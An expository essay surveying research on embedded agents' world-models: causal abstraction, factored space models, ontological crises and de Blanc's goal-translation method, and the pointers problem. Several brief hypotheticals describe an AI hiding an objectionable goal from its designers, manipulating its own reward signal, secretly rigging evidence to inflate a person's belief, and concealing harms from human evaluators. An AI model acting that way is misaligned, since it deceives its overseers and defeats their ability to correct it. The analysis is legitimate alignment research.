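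According to the paper, it is also unclear what an agent in a partially observed environment would have to learn about latent variables. Models with different latent variables can make the same predictions about observations, so we can't tell which variables an agent uses from its competence at goals about observations. The theorem doesn't show that the agent plans with its model or knows which of two simultaneous changes causes the other.

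### The smallest sufficient world

*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) studies how small a simulated world can be while an AI agent inside it still can't distinguish it from the real one. The aim is to let designers test agents in such simulations before deployment. A simulation only has to reproduce the probabilities of the outcomes the agent would receive after each possible series of actions, which the paper calls the interface. The results hold for any agent, however intelligent.

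A designer can shrink a simulation without changing its interface by merging bisimilar states. This doesn't always produce the smallest simulation, because a state can be redundant without being equivalent to any other single state. For example, it might behave exactly like an even mixture of two others. Designers can always remove this redundancy if they allow some of the model's "probabilities" to be negative. But they can't run such a model by drawing one state after another at random, and its states are hard to interpret. Rosas and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability.

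A designer can give a simulation hidden states, but an agent that learns from experience has only its own history. The agent's smallest perfect model merges two histories into one state if they lead to the same forecasts for every sequence of future actions. Rosas and colleagues prove that this model is unique, and that any perfect model built only from past information reduces to it once equivalent states are merged. The smallest model therefore contains everything about the world that the agent could use to predict its observations.

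An agent may need much more memory to predict a world than a designer needs to simulate it. For the group with leaving probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, a simulation needs only the three states a, b and c, but an agent that sees only the groups would need an unlimited number of counts to predict perfectly. Emmy's memory is finite, so she could only approximate those predictions.

A model that predicts perfectly may still leave out what an agent's goal refers to. For example, a water tank whose gauge reads two litres too high has the same minimal model as a tank with an accurate gauge if the readings have the same probabilities after every series of actions. An agent therefore can't learn from the model how much water the tank holds.

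## Several models of one world at different levels

An agent whose tasks call for different details can keep several models of the same world. Someone who runs a building's heating might use average room temperatures for most decisions and a plan of the pipes and pumps when a radiator stays cold. Demski and Garrabrant picture such an agent as having several Bayesian networks, which are diagrams whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. The agent has limited processing power, so it must rely mainly on the less accurate networks and decide when to consult a more accurate one. It also has to translate between the networks, because their variables don't match exactly, and it may find that the networks contradict each other.

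### Approximation errors and contradictions

Demski and Garrabrant write that a contradiction between levels may be harmless, because a high-level model is only an approximation, or it may mean that one of the models needs revision. They don't say how to tell which is the case.

How quickly evidence counts against a coarse model depends on how far its predictions differ from those of a finer one. Suppose the coarse model gives a pump a 20 per cent chance of failing to start, and the finer model is right. If the finer model implies 21 per cent, the divergence is about 0.0004 bits per start, so the coarse model would take more than 2,000 starts, on average, to fall one bit behind in log score. If the finer model implies 50 per cent, the coarse model falls a bit behind about every three starts. A single failure would refute a coarse model that ruled out failure altogether.

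It also matters whether the disagreement changes what the agent should do. Suppose the agent wants to warm a room, and its coarse model predicts that opening a valve will warm it by 2 degrees. If the finer model predicts 1.8 degrees, the agent should open the valve either way. If the finer model predicts that opening the valve will drain the system and cool the room, the agent should open it under the coarse model but not under the finer one. At least one of the models is then wrong about something the agent needs to know.

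A finer model can be less reliable than a coarser one. A commenter on *Embedded World-Models* pointed to work by Paul Davis at RAND on combining military simulations. Davis warned that people usually build detailed components for particular purposes, and that these components depend on unwritten assumptions about context. For example, a detailed plan of a building's pipes may be out of date because someone has moved a valve since it was drawn.

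### Intervening and abstracting in either order

An agent needs its models to agree about the effects of its actions. In a causal model, each variable has an equation that determines its value from other variables and from outside factors, which may be random. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a room with a window and two light bulbs. Someone who can't reach the switch can still remove either bulb, but can't turn one on or block the daylight. Each model therefore includes a list of allowed interventions.

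Let $\tau$ be the map from low-level states to high-level states, and let $\omega$ be a map from low-level interventions to high-level ones. Rubenstein and colleagues call the high-level model an exact transformation of the low-level one if

$$\tau\left(P_L^{\,i}\right) = P_H^{\,\omega(i)}$$

for every allowed low-level intervention $i$. On the left, the agent intervenes in the low-level model and then abstracts the resulting distribution. On the right, it translates the intervention and carries it out in the high-level model. If the agent heats a gas, for example, it can work out how every particle's motion changes and then calculate the temperature and pressure, or it can reason about temperature and pressure directly. The two answers have to be the same. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces*, a 2024 paper, sums up the condition as a requirement that interventions and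 transformations commute.

Rubenstein and colleagues place two further conditions on $\omega$. Every high-level intervention must correspond to at least one low-level intervention, so that an agent could carry it out. The map must also preserve order, meaning that if one low-level intervention only adds to another, the same must be true of their high-level counterparts. Suppose the high-level variable is the sum of two low-level ones, the first normally equal to 1 and the second random. Setting the second to 0 makes the sum 1, and setting the first to 0 as well makes the sum 0. At the low level the agent has added a second intervention to the first, but at the high level it has undone the first, so it can't use the high-level model to plan one step at a time.

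Averages can meet all these conditions. Suppose several heaters warm several rooms in different proportions, but at a given setting each heater adds the same total number of degrees across the rooms. The average room temperature then depends only on the average setting. If one heater were more powerful, two combinations with the same average setting could give different average temperatures. The transformation is exact only if the agent sets all the heaters together, because setting just one leaves the average setting undetermined.

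### Closing the loopholes

In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) argue that the definition of an exact transformation admits models that nobody would call abstractions of each other. Suppose one model describes a lamp that is certain to be on, another describes a bridge that is certain to be standing, and the only allowed intervention in either is to do nothing. A map that sends every state of the lamp to "standing" satisfies the definition.

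Part of their remedy is to require consistency no matter what probabilities the outside factors have. Otherwise, a high-level model can pass because the situations where it fails have probability zero. They also require every high-level state to correspond to some low-level state. This excludes the map from the lamp to the bridge, because that map never uses the state "collapsed".

Another loophole is the freedom to choose $\omega$ separately from $\tau$. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, the second variable copies the first in the first model, and the two variables are independent in the second model. Suppose the only allowed interventions are setting the first variable in the first model and setting both variables to the same value in the second. Each model is then a consistent transformation of the other, although only the first contains a causal link. *Neural Causal Abstractions*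 (2024) gives a similar case, in which a causal link disappears from the high-level model without violating the definition. It also notes that allowing fewer interventions weakens the connection between the levels.

Beckers and Halpern therefore derive $\omega$ from $\tau$. A low-level intervention counts as "set $Y$ to $y$" only if $\tau$ maps the states it leaves possible onto exactly the high-level states in which $Y$ equals $y$. They call a high-level model that meets all these requirements a $\tau$-abstraction.

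Under their strong abstraction, the modeller can no longer choose a convenient list of allowed interventions. Every high-level intervention must have a low-level counterpart, and the two models must give matching results for every low-level intervention that $\omega$ can translate. Some useful descriptions fail this test. Suppose the low-level model gives a body's mass, speed and height, and the high-level model gives its kinetic and potential energy. Setting the mass alone leaves every combination of energies possible, since speed and height could be anything, so $\omega$ translates it as no intervention. But if a body of 1 kilogram is moving at 1 metre per second at a height of 1 metre, changing its mass to 2 kilograms doubles both energies. The description is still a $\tau$-abstraction for an agent that can only set all three quantities together.

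High-level variables can also constrain each other. Suppose a model has two variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half of a 100-by-100 image and the number in the left half. No intervention can set the first to 5,000 and the second to 0, because the halves share 2,500 pixels.

Beckers and Halpern expect most practical cases to be constructive abstractions, in which each high-level variable summarises a separate cluster of low-level variables. For example, a model of an election might replace 99 voters with the vote totals of three groups of 33. They conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, given a few minor technical conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) presents strong abstractions that are not constructive, but these may not refute the conjecture, because it did not specify the technical conditions.

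### Setting total cholesterol

Suppose a doctor wants to set a patient's total cholesterol to 200 milligrams per decilitre. This could be 150 of LDL and 50 of HDL, or 100 of each. Rubenstein and colleagues report the scientific consensus that LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it. Setting the total to 200 therefore has no definite effect on the patient's health, because the effect depends on the combination. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and their experiments conflicted. Some found that diets that raised the total increased heart disease, and others found the opposite.

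In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines work through a hypothetical version in which each type of cholesterol is either high or low. HDL is high in 20 per cent of people and LDL in 40 per cent, independently. In their first case the two types have opposite effects on heart disease, and in their second only total cholesterol affects it.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk when the types have opposite effects | Risk when only the total matters |
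|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% | 10% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% | 30% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% | 30% |
| High | High | High | 30% | 80% |

In the first case, 48 per cent of the population has heart disease, as does 61 per cent of the people whose total is medium. An agent that only predicts can use the second figure. But if an agent sets someone's total to medium, that person's risk becomes 10 or 80 per cent, depending on how the agent does so. Spirtes and Scheines conclude that, without further information, the most informative answer is the full range of possible effects. In infra-Bayesian terms, this answer is a partial hypothesis. They also warn that a randomised trial would produce a single figure without showing that it depended on the treatment used to change the total.

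In the second case, setting the total to medium gives a risk of 30 per cent however the agent does it. The total is therefore an adequate variable for heart disease, but it may be inadequate for something else. Spirtes and Scheines include another disease that depends only on HDL, with a probability of 90 per cent if HDL is high and 20 per cent if it is low. Setting the total to medium has no definite effect on that disease.

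An abstraction for action must therefore keep whatever changes the effect of the agent's available interventions, at least on the things that matter to it. What it must keep depends on the agent's abilities as well as on the world. If the only available diet always produces low HDL and high LDL, then setting total cholesterol to medium in the first case always gives a risk of 80 per cent. If someone then invents a drug that produces the opposite combination, the effect of setting the total becomes ambiguous, although nothing about the human body has changed. Lumpability under every action likewise depends on which actions are available. An embedded agent that improves its tools or itself keeps gaining new interventions, so it can't rely on checking its abstractions only once.

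Exact agreement between levels is rare, and Rubenstein and colleagues suggest that a slightly inaccurate model with few variables may be preferable to an accurate but complex one. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) builds on $\tau$-abstraction because exact transformations are arguably too flexible. A simple measure of the error is the largest gap, over the allowed interventions, between the results of intervening before abstracting and intervening after. If a medium total can mean a risk of either 10 or 80 per cent, any single forecast will be wrong by at least 35 percentage points in one of the two cases. If the two risks were 29 and 31 per cent, a forecast of 30 would be off by only one point, and most agents could treat the difference as harmless.

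### Both levels in one model

Causal abstraction keeps each level in a separate model and connects the models with a map. An agent might prefer a single model that contains both the particles of a gas and its temperature. Bayesian networks handle this badly, because the particles' energies completely determine the temperature.

A Bayesian network represents independence through d-separation, a rule for telling from the graph which variables give no further information about each other once the agent knows certain others. Ideally, the graph shows exactly the independences that hold. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) show in *Factored space models* that this is generally impossible when some variables determine others. Suppose the variables are the energies of all the particles, the temperature, and the reading of a slightly unreliable thermometer. Once the agent knows the temperature,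 the individual energies tell it nothing more about the reading. Once it knows the energies, the temperature adds nothing either, because the agent can calculate it from them. Any Bayesian network that showed both of these independences would also show that the reading is independent of the energies and temperature together, which is false. The obvious graph, with arrows from the energies to the temperature and from there to the reading, shows the first independence but misses the second.

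A factored space model instead describes each possible world as a combination of values, one for each of several independent factors. Any function of the factors is a variable, whatever its level of detail. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it, and two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no factors.

With two separate coins, the factors are the two faces. The history of the first face contains only the first factor, while the history of whether the coins match contains both. If the coins are fair, the first face gives no information about whether they match. But if the second coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, the probability of a match is 51 per cent when the first coin lands heads and 49 per cent when it lands tails. The earlier independence depended on the exact probabilities, so the two variables are not structurally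 independent. The two faces are structurally independent, and they remain statistically independent whatever the bias of each coin.

When the agent learns something, the histories can change. Once it knows that the coins match, each face determines the other, so the history of each contains both factors.

In the gas example, the factors are the particles' energies and the thermometer's random error. If the agent knows the temperature, the reading depends only on the error, while the energies depend only on the energy factors. If it knows the energies, the temperature is fixed and its history is empty. A single model therefore represents both independences. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent given a third if and only if they are statistically independent given it under every distribution that makes the factors independent. They can also turn any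 Bayesian network into a factored space model that represents the same independences, but some factored space models have no matching Bayesian network.

They also use histories to define an order in time. One variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's, so the first face comes before the match. They suggest that a theory without fixed levels might help explain systems in which a high-level summary affects the details it summarises, such as an agent that thinks about its own thoughts.

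Their main theorem concerns independence, not the effects of interventions, so it doesn't replace the consistency condition. It also takes the factors as given. Any distribution over a finite set of outcomes has a trivial one-factor model, in which no two nonconstant variables are structurally independent, and it may have many other models. An agent would still have to find a useful set of factors. It would also need enough memory to store them, and a particle-level model of one litre of gas would have to cover about $10^{22}$ particles.

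Cartesian frames, which Garrabrant introduced in 2020, model how an agent's abilities depend on the level of description. A Cartesian frame is a table with a row for each of the agent's options, a column for each way the rest of the world might be, and the resulting world in each cell. To make the frame coarser, one replaces each world with its coarse description and keeps the rows and columns the same. An agent can observe a fact if, for any two of its options, it has a third that leads to the same world as the first when the fact holds and the same world as the second when it doesn't.

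A fact can be observable in the coarse world but not in the fine one. Suppose the coarse world records only the weather and whether the agent carries an umbrella. An agent that can look out of the window can observe rain, because looking lets it combine "always carry" and "never carry" into "carry if it rains". But if the finer world also records whether the agent looked, no option matches "always carry without looking" in the rain and "never carry without looking" in the sun, because the agent must look to tell which applies. A coarse model may therefore leave out a change that observing makes to the world, which a finer model includes.

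### When to change level

These theories describe how levels should fit together, but none gives a rule for when an agent should switch levels. A natural rule from decision theory is to consult the finer model when the expected improvement in the agent's decision outweighs the resources needed to consult it.

In Spirtes and Scheines's first case, suppose a doctor can give patients with medium totals a treatment that makes both types of cholesterol low, which leaves them with a risk of 40 per cent. If the doctor can't distinguish the types, it is best to treat all of these patients, because their average risk without treatment is 61 per cent. A test that distinguishes the types would let the doctor treat only the patients with high LDL, and the average risk would fall to about 32 per cent. The test is worth using if reducing the risk by eight percentage points is worth more than the test costs.

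However, this calculation uses the finer model. A doctor whose only variable is total cholesterol can't work out the value of a distinction their model doesn't contain. An agent with the finer model could do the calculation, but this might take as much processing as it had hoped to save.

A less demanding approach is to look for signs that the coarse model has left something out. One sign is that the same high-level intervention has different effects when the agent carries it out in different ways, as in the conflicting cholesterol experiments. An agent that always uses the same method would never see this, so it should sometimes vary its methods when mistakes would do little harm.

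An agent can also detect a missing distinction from other records, without an experiment. In the first case, among people with a medium total, the risk of heart disease is 36 per cent for those who have the disease associated with HDL and 77 per cent for those who don't. That disease doesn't itself cause heart disease in the example, so the difference suggests that people with the same total differ in some other way that affects their risk. In the second case, the risk is 30 per cent in both groups. Spirtes and Scheines find that the data then support a definite prediction about the effect of setting the total, even for an agent that allows for hidden ambiguity. But they had no general conditions under which data would reveal that their method was unreliable, and the agent may not have recorded anything related to the missing distinction.

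Even with a reliable warning, the agent wouldn't know which model to use next. Another commenter on *Embedded World-Models* pointed out that two models may differ without either being finer than the other. One model might group people into families, another into organisations and a third into ideologies, and each might be useful for different problems. If the model based on families fails, the agent may need either of the other two, or a model of individual people. Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge that they provide no criterion for choosing among the exact transformations of a model, so consistency with the low-level model would not be enough to decide which one to use.

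## Ontological crises and de Blanc's method of translating goals

When an agent replaces one of its models, its goal may refer to something the new model doesn't contain. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent with a classical physics model has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the designer can easily state the goal in terms of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its utility function still needs the movement of atoms as an input, but the new model doesn't supply it. The agent ranks plans by the utility of their results, so it has to resolve this before it can plan.

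### What counts as a crisis

Much can go wrong for this agent without causing a crisis. If it expects the room to be at 20 degrees and finds it at 15, it is surprised, but its utility function still gives a value for the new temperature. If someone resets the target to 18 degrees, the agent has a different goal, but the goal is as clear as before. If the agent is unsure where the atoms are, it can average the utility over the possible arrangements, since each has a utility.

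De Blanc separates this last kind of uncertainty, about which state the world is in, from uncertainty about which model is correct. He adds that it may be better to drop the distinction. An agent could have a single model and a utility function that covers only some of the model's states. A crisis would then be a gap in the utility function, and the agent would have to generalise the function to the remaining states.

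An agent that never replaces its ontology avoids an ontological crisis in de Blanc's sense. It would explain quantum observations in terms of atoms as well as it could, perhaps with growing confusion, and its goal would still apply. But the goal might no longer match what its designers intended. De Blanc thinks an agent with a fixed ontology can't be very powerful. He imagines that before switching the agent on, its designers write a utility function for one ontology they understand and a procedure for translating it into every other ontology the agent might adopt.

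Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, describes the problem more broadly as ensuring that a change of ontology doesn't change a goal's effect on the world. He argues that this covers several problems of differing difficulty. The level of detail may change, as when subatomic particles replace atoms, or it may stay the same while the context changes, as when an agent learns that pointing a finger is neutral in one culture and insulting in another.

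Pärnpuu treats "warrantless goals" as a special case, such as finding the sister of someone who has no sister. The agent's ontology includes sisters, so the goal is well defined but impossible to achieve. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes stating a goal as a specification that the agent matches to structures in its learned model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching, and it may not know whether the world lacks the object or the model lacks a way to describe it. This could happen before the agent has ever replaced a model.

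### What a bad repair can leave behind

The danger of an ontological crisis depends on what remains of the agent's goal afterwards. An agent that could no longer predict anything would be harmless, but this is unlikely, since an agent normally adopts a new model because it predicts better.

More likely, the agent would understand the world but have a scrambled utility function. Suppose the temperature agent's new utilities vary wildly between microscopic arrangements that have the same temperature. The agent can control the temperature but not the arrangement, so all its actions seem about equally good. It might then do nothing, but nobody could rely on this, because it might instead pursue some tiny remaining difference in expected utility, or its subsystems might carry on with their own tasks without overall direction.

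If the scrambled goal is something the agent can influence, such as the air pressure, the agent will pursue it competently. The designers might notice such a strange goal and intervene. They are less likely to notice a goal that is almost right, such as keeping rooms at 20 degrees and cooling the people in them to the same temperature. A strange goal could also go unnoticed, because a capable agent that depends on its designers has a reason to hide a goal they would object to.

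### Goals about percepts

De Blanc points out that an agent can avoid the crisis if its goal refers only to its percepts, because the possible sequences of percepts stay the same whatever the agent believes causes them. AIXI has a goal of this kind, based on reward, and animals partly rely on similar reward-based learning.

An agent that wanted its thermometer to read 20 degrees could keep this goal after learning quantum mechanics, but it could also achieve the goal by sealing the thermometer in a small heated box. This is essentially why de Blanc rejects such goals. People who build an agent care about how it changes its environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. The agent may also try to manipulate whatever produces the signal. De Blanc would rather put the external goal into the utility function itself, even though this exposes the agent to ontological crises.

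Percepts may also be a less stable basis for an embedded agent's goal than they seem. Demski and Garrabrant raise the possibility that an agent's world contains a copy of it. If Emmy's world contains a copy of her, "my thermometer reads 20" could refer to either copy's thermometer, so even this goal depends on how her model describes the world. If she replaces the thermometer with an infrared camera, her goal refers to percepts she no longer receives. De Blanc's method assumes that the agent's sensors never change, and he leaves sensor replacement as an open problem.

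### Translating a utility function

De Blanc's method applies to finite state models, which have a fixed list of hidden states. At each step, the model takes in the agent's action $x$ and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the previous state and are given by a matrix $T^x$. It then produces a percept, with probabilities that depend on the new state and are given by a matrix $A$. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

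The agent needs a map $\phi$ that gives, for each new state, a probability distribution over the old states. The map runs from new to old because the utility function $U$ takes old states as its input. The utility of a new state $s$ is then the average

$$(U \circ \phi)(s) = \sum_r \phi(r \mid s)\, U(r)$$

over the old states $r$. If a new state corresponds with equal probability to two old states with utilities of 0 and 1, its utility is 0.5.

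De Blanc wants $\phi$ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models differ only in those names, $\phi$ should match each state with its counterpart, and if their structures are nearly identical, it should come close to doing so. He considers the second case important because he expects two models of the same reality to resemble each other.

To measure how good a match is, he introduces a second map, $\phi^{-1}$, from old states to new ones. It need not be a true inverse. The two maps should let each model simulate the other, as in bisimulation. An agent could predict the result of an action in the new model by translating its state into the old model, applying the action there and translating the result back. So $\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi$ should be close to $T_1^x$, and likewise $\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}$ should be close to $T_0^x$. The models should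 also agree about percepts, so $A_0\phi$ should be close to $A_1$, and $A_1\phi^{-1}$ to $A_0$. De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, added up over the states. The best pair of maps minimises

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1})$$

This version follows de Blanc's verbal description. The formula printed in his paper has $\phi^{-1}A_0\phi$ and $\phi A_1\phi^{-1}$ in the terms for percepts, which can't be right because $A_0$ outputs percepts, while $\phi^{-1}$ takes old states as input.

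A commenter in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a forum discussion of the paper, asked why de Blanc chose the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is not symmetric. His sum is still symmetric between the old and new models, because swapping them only reorders its terms.

De Blanc's maps only have to fit as well as possible. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) later defined a stricter translation, a linear map that must convert one ontology's description into the other's exactly.

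### The corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc tested his method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. At each step it moves one cell left or right, or stays where it is if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, so the second and third cells look the same. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

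The two models can't match exactly, because crossing the corridor takes three moves in one and four in the other. De Blanc used a hill-climbing program, which starts with random maps and makes small improvements until it finds no more. The table shows the map $\phi$ from the best of ten runs. It also shows the translated utilities for de Blanc's goal and for a goal he didn't consider, standing in the second cell.

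| New cell | Matching old cell, with probability | Utility for "right end" | Utility for "second cell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | First (1) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Second (1) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Second (0.503) or third (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | Third (1) | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | Fourth (1) | 1 | 0 |

The goal of standing at the right end translates cleanly. De Blanc considers this the most plausible answer, though he allows that someone might prefer to stop one step short because the corridor is longer than expected. The translation works because the right end is easy to identify in both models, as the only place with its percept and the only one where moving right has no effect.

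The fit is worse in the middle of the corridor. With these maps, $A_0\phi$ matches $A_1$ up to rounding, but the predictions of movement are poor. An agent that moves right from new cell 2 should arrive in cell 3. Predicting this through the old model, it gives cell 3 a probability of only 28 per cent and cell 4 72 per cent. De Blanc remarks that an agent can translate a state into the other model and back and nearly recover it. This is true at the ends of the corridor, but new cell 3 comes back as itself with probability only 0.276. Some loss is unavoidable, since four states can't preserve the differences between five.

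### Which cell was the second cell?

*Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, observes that writers on the subject usually choose crises with a fairly obvious resolution. The goal of standing in the second cell has no such resolution. The published map gives new cell 2 a utility of 1 and new cell 3 about half that. Whether this is right depends on why the designer chose the second cell. If the designer wanted the agent next to the left end, only new cell 2 should count, but if the aim was to have it two steps from the right end, only new cell 3 should. The designer might also have wanted the agent a third of the way along the corridor, which now falls between the two cells, closer to cell 2. All these reasons lead to the same utility function on the old corridor, so the agent can't tell from that function which reason the designer had.

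The translation also affects how the agent behaves. The agent can't stand still in the middle of the corridor, because it can only move left or right. In the old corridor it could spend at most half its time in the second cell, and it was indifferent between spending the other half in the first or the third. In the new corridor, alternating between cells 2 and 3 gives an average utility of about 0.75 per step, while alternating between cells 1 and 2 gives 0.5. The agent therefore alternates between 2 and 3, which is as good as possible whether the designer meant cell 2 or cell 3. An agent that could also stand still would stay in cell 2, and would always be in the wrong place if the designer had meant cell 3.

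How the agent discovered the extra cell might settle the question. If a partition had hidden a cell between the second and third, the old second cell is new cell 2. If the hidden cell was between the first and second, the old second cell is new cell 3. The new model is the same in both cases, so de Blanc's method gives the same translation. Real discoveries often come with this kind of information. Special relativity, for example, includes a rule for combining velocities, which shows when simply adding them is accurate enough.

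Even so, the exact relationship between two theories may not determine how to translate a goal from one to the other. Suppose an agent must maximise the time people spend happy. In Newtonian physics, the same amount of time passes for everyone. Under relativity, a traveller moving at 60 per cent of the speed of light ages eight years while ten years pass on Earth. The agent can calculate both figures, but a designer working in Newtonian physics would not have needed to specify which one to count.

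### What the fit ignores

De Blanc's method fits $\phi$ to the models' movements and percepts without using the utility function, so it can fail to distinguish states that behave alike but have very different utilities. Suppose a sealed crate contains either an original painting or a forgery, and the agent can only keep the crate or burn it. The original has a utility of 1, the forgery −1, and ashes 0. If the agent is 90 per cent sure that it has the original, keeping the crate has an expected utility of 0.8.

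Suppose the agent adopts a new model of matter that still distinguishes the original from the forgery. A map that swaps the two predicts every movement and percept as well as the correct map, so both maps get the same score. If the search finds the swapped map, the agent calculates that keeping the crate is worth −0.8 and burns it. The error follows from de Blanc's requirement that the names of states not matter, because here only the names distinguish the original from the forgery.

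Most states that differ in value also differ at least slightly in behaviour, but the difference may be too small to ensure that the method matches them correctly. If the original rattles 51 per cent of the time and the forgery 49 per cent, the swapped map's score is worse by less than 0.005 bits. By comparison, even the best maps that de Blanc found for the corridor have an error of 1.8 bits for a single move to the right from new cell 2. A search could easily accept the swapped map, or accept its small extra error in exchange for a better fit in a part of the model unrelated to the goal. The sum also counts every state equally, regardless of how rarely the agent visits it or how much is at stake there.

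The method also can't detect when a new state is unlike anything in the old model. Suppose the fifth cell contains a pit that would destroy the agent. $\phi$ must still represent that cell as a mixture of ordinary ones. Since every new utility is an average of old utilities, the agent can't rate the pit as worse than the worst cell it already knew.

In its search, de Blanc's program found several local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves even though a better one may exist elsewhere. Different solutions can give different utilities, so an agent's goals after a crisis could depend on where its search started.

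De Blanc acknowledges that the method is ad hoc and intractable for large ontologies. In the corridor example, $\phi$ has 20 entries. A model with 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion states, so a state-by-state map between two such models would have about $10^{18}$ entries. An embedded agent is unlikely to have room for a table that large. De Blanc suggests looking for efficient ways to map between large, structured ontologies, and mentions continuous models and models with time steps of different lengths.

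Another commenter in the forum discussion thought it was too early to look for specific algorithms, because choosing and upgrading ontologies raises so many hard philosophical problems. De Blanc makes modest claims for his algorithm and says he hopes to start discussion of the subject rather than settle it. He also proposes studying how people reinterpret their values when their ontology changes, since this might help in building agents that act on human values.

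### Why people's values survived new physics

People still wanted warm rooms after physicists had replaced classical mechanics with quantum mechanics. Demski and Garrabrant offer an explanation, which has the following steps:

- Everything people value exists only in high-level models.
- People's values are therefore not defined in terms of the low level.
- A revolution in physics changes the low-level model but leaves the high-level models largely as they were.
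- People can therefore keep their values through such a revolution.

Demski and Garrabrant leave the third step implicit, saying only that the claim about where values exist "seems fair". De Blanc's temperature example gives that claim some support. Someone who wants a warm room doesn't usually care about the atoms themselves. The agent had a crisis because its designer defined temperature by the movement of atoms, and a goal that referred to temperature directly might have survived the change.

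The assumption that the levels change separately is less secure. Some people believe that nobody deserves blame unless their choices are free from physical law. For them, a discovery about the physics of the brain could also remove blameworthy people from the high-level model. Here a value depends on the low level because of a belief about what high-level things, such as blameworthy people, must be like.

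Keeping the high-level model is also not enough for an agent that plans with the low-level one. To choose between two predicted arrangements of particles, the agent has to know which one contains a warm room. It therefore needs a map from the new low-level states to the old high-level ones, the same kind of map as $\phi$. People mostly avoid this problem because they still plan in terms of rooms and radiators and use physics only for particular questions.

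Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge in a footnote that their argument doesn't cover radical shifts at the high level, which they would also like to address. Such a shift can happen without new physics. Suppose someone wants every person to have an equal say in a decision, and it becomes possible to copy people. If one voter makes a thousand copies of herself, the goal doesn't specify whether they have a thousand votes or share one, because it was defined on the assumption that a person stays a single person. De Blanc's corridor is a simpler example. Its cells are ordinary places, and the agent would face the same crisis whatever it believed about atoms.

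## Carrying beliefs and values into a new ontology

An agent that replaces its ontology has to restate its values and beliefs in the new one. De Blanc uses a map to translate a single agent's values from its old model to its new one. The same problem arises between two agents when a person wants help from an AI system that models the world differently.

### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth describes a Bayesian decision-maker who has a causal model of the world and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Most variables in the model are latent. People infer trees, cars and other people's feelings from what reaches their eyes and ears, and they mostly value these inferred things. Someone may hope that a friend who vanished ten years ago is living happily, even if they never find out, because they care about the friend's happiness and not just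 their own belief about it.

But a latent variable may not correspond to anything real. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. This person, too, wants the ghosts to actually be happy, not just to believe they are, but if there are no ghosts, an assistant has nothing to improve. The pointers problem is to find what the latent variables in a person's model correspond to in the world or in another agent's model, and to define "correspond".

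A goal defined in one model may have nothing to refer to in another, even if both models make the same predictions. Suppose a woman believes that a magnet under the table links the two coins, and she wants it to pull toward heads. Her assistant believes instead that the first coin influences the second. Its model predicts the throws as well as hers does, but has no variable that corresponds to her goal. If the assistant instead tries to raise her estimate that the magnet pulled toward heads, it can secretly place both coins heads up, which will make her 97 per cent sure that it did.

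Wentworth shows how similar failures could arise in practice. An AI might ask people to rank possible worlds from pictures. They would rank worlds low if the news showed mass graves, but would miss massacres that the pictures left out, so the AI might learn to keep massacres out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead works only if they can predict the consequences. Some actions may not fit into their models of the world at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern thinker's. Observing people's choices is not enough either, because people care about strangers whom their choices never affect.

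An AI that adopts the person's model may therefore predict badly, while one that uses its own may be unable to represent what the person values. Wentworth is still optimistic about many concepts, such as the concept of a tree, which refers to a pattern that recurs across the Earth. An alien could discover that examining one tree gives information about others.

Demski, whose name for the problem Wentworth had adopted, replied in the comments that an outside solution should not be imposed on the person. If an AI pursues someone's utility function using beliefs the person doesn't share, it may make plans that the person has good reason to distrust. Demski wants the AI to also learn the prior the person would endorse on reflection, and how they would want to handle concepts that turn out to be mistaken. Wentworth agreed that cases like the ghosts need this kind of judgement. He still expected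 a general method to find most correspondences and to report an error when none exists, which is much safer than returning a wrong match.

### Which atoms count as carbon?

The article *Ontology identification* examines the problem through an agent whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal seems precise, since the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent has unlimited computing power, so any remaining difficulty has another cause.

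AIXI could not adopt this goal directly. Its hypotheses are arbitrary programs, and only their inputs and outputs have a known meaning. A program that predicts a webcam's signal may contain a detailed model of the world, but there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in it. Rewarding AIXI for pictures of diamonds would fail for the same reason de Blanc rejects goals about percepts.

Suppose its designers, who know about atoms but not nuclei, instead allow only hypotheses in which the world consists of indivisible atoms. They can then write a utility function that counts carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. When the agent sees evidence of nuclear and quantum physics, the simplest explanation available to it is that a giant computer, made of indivisible atoms, simulates those effects and controls the webcam. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside this imaginary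 computer.

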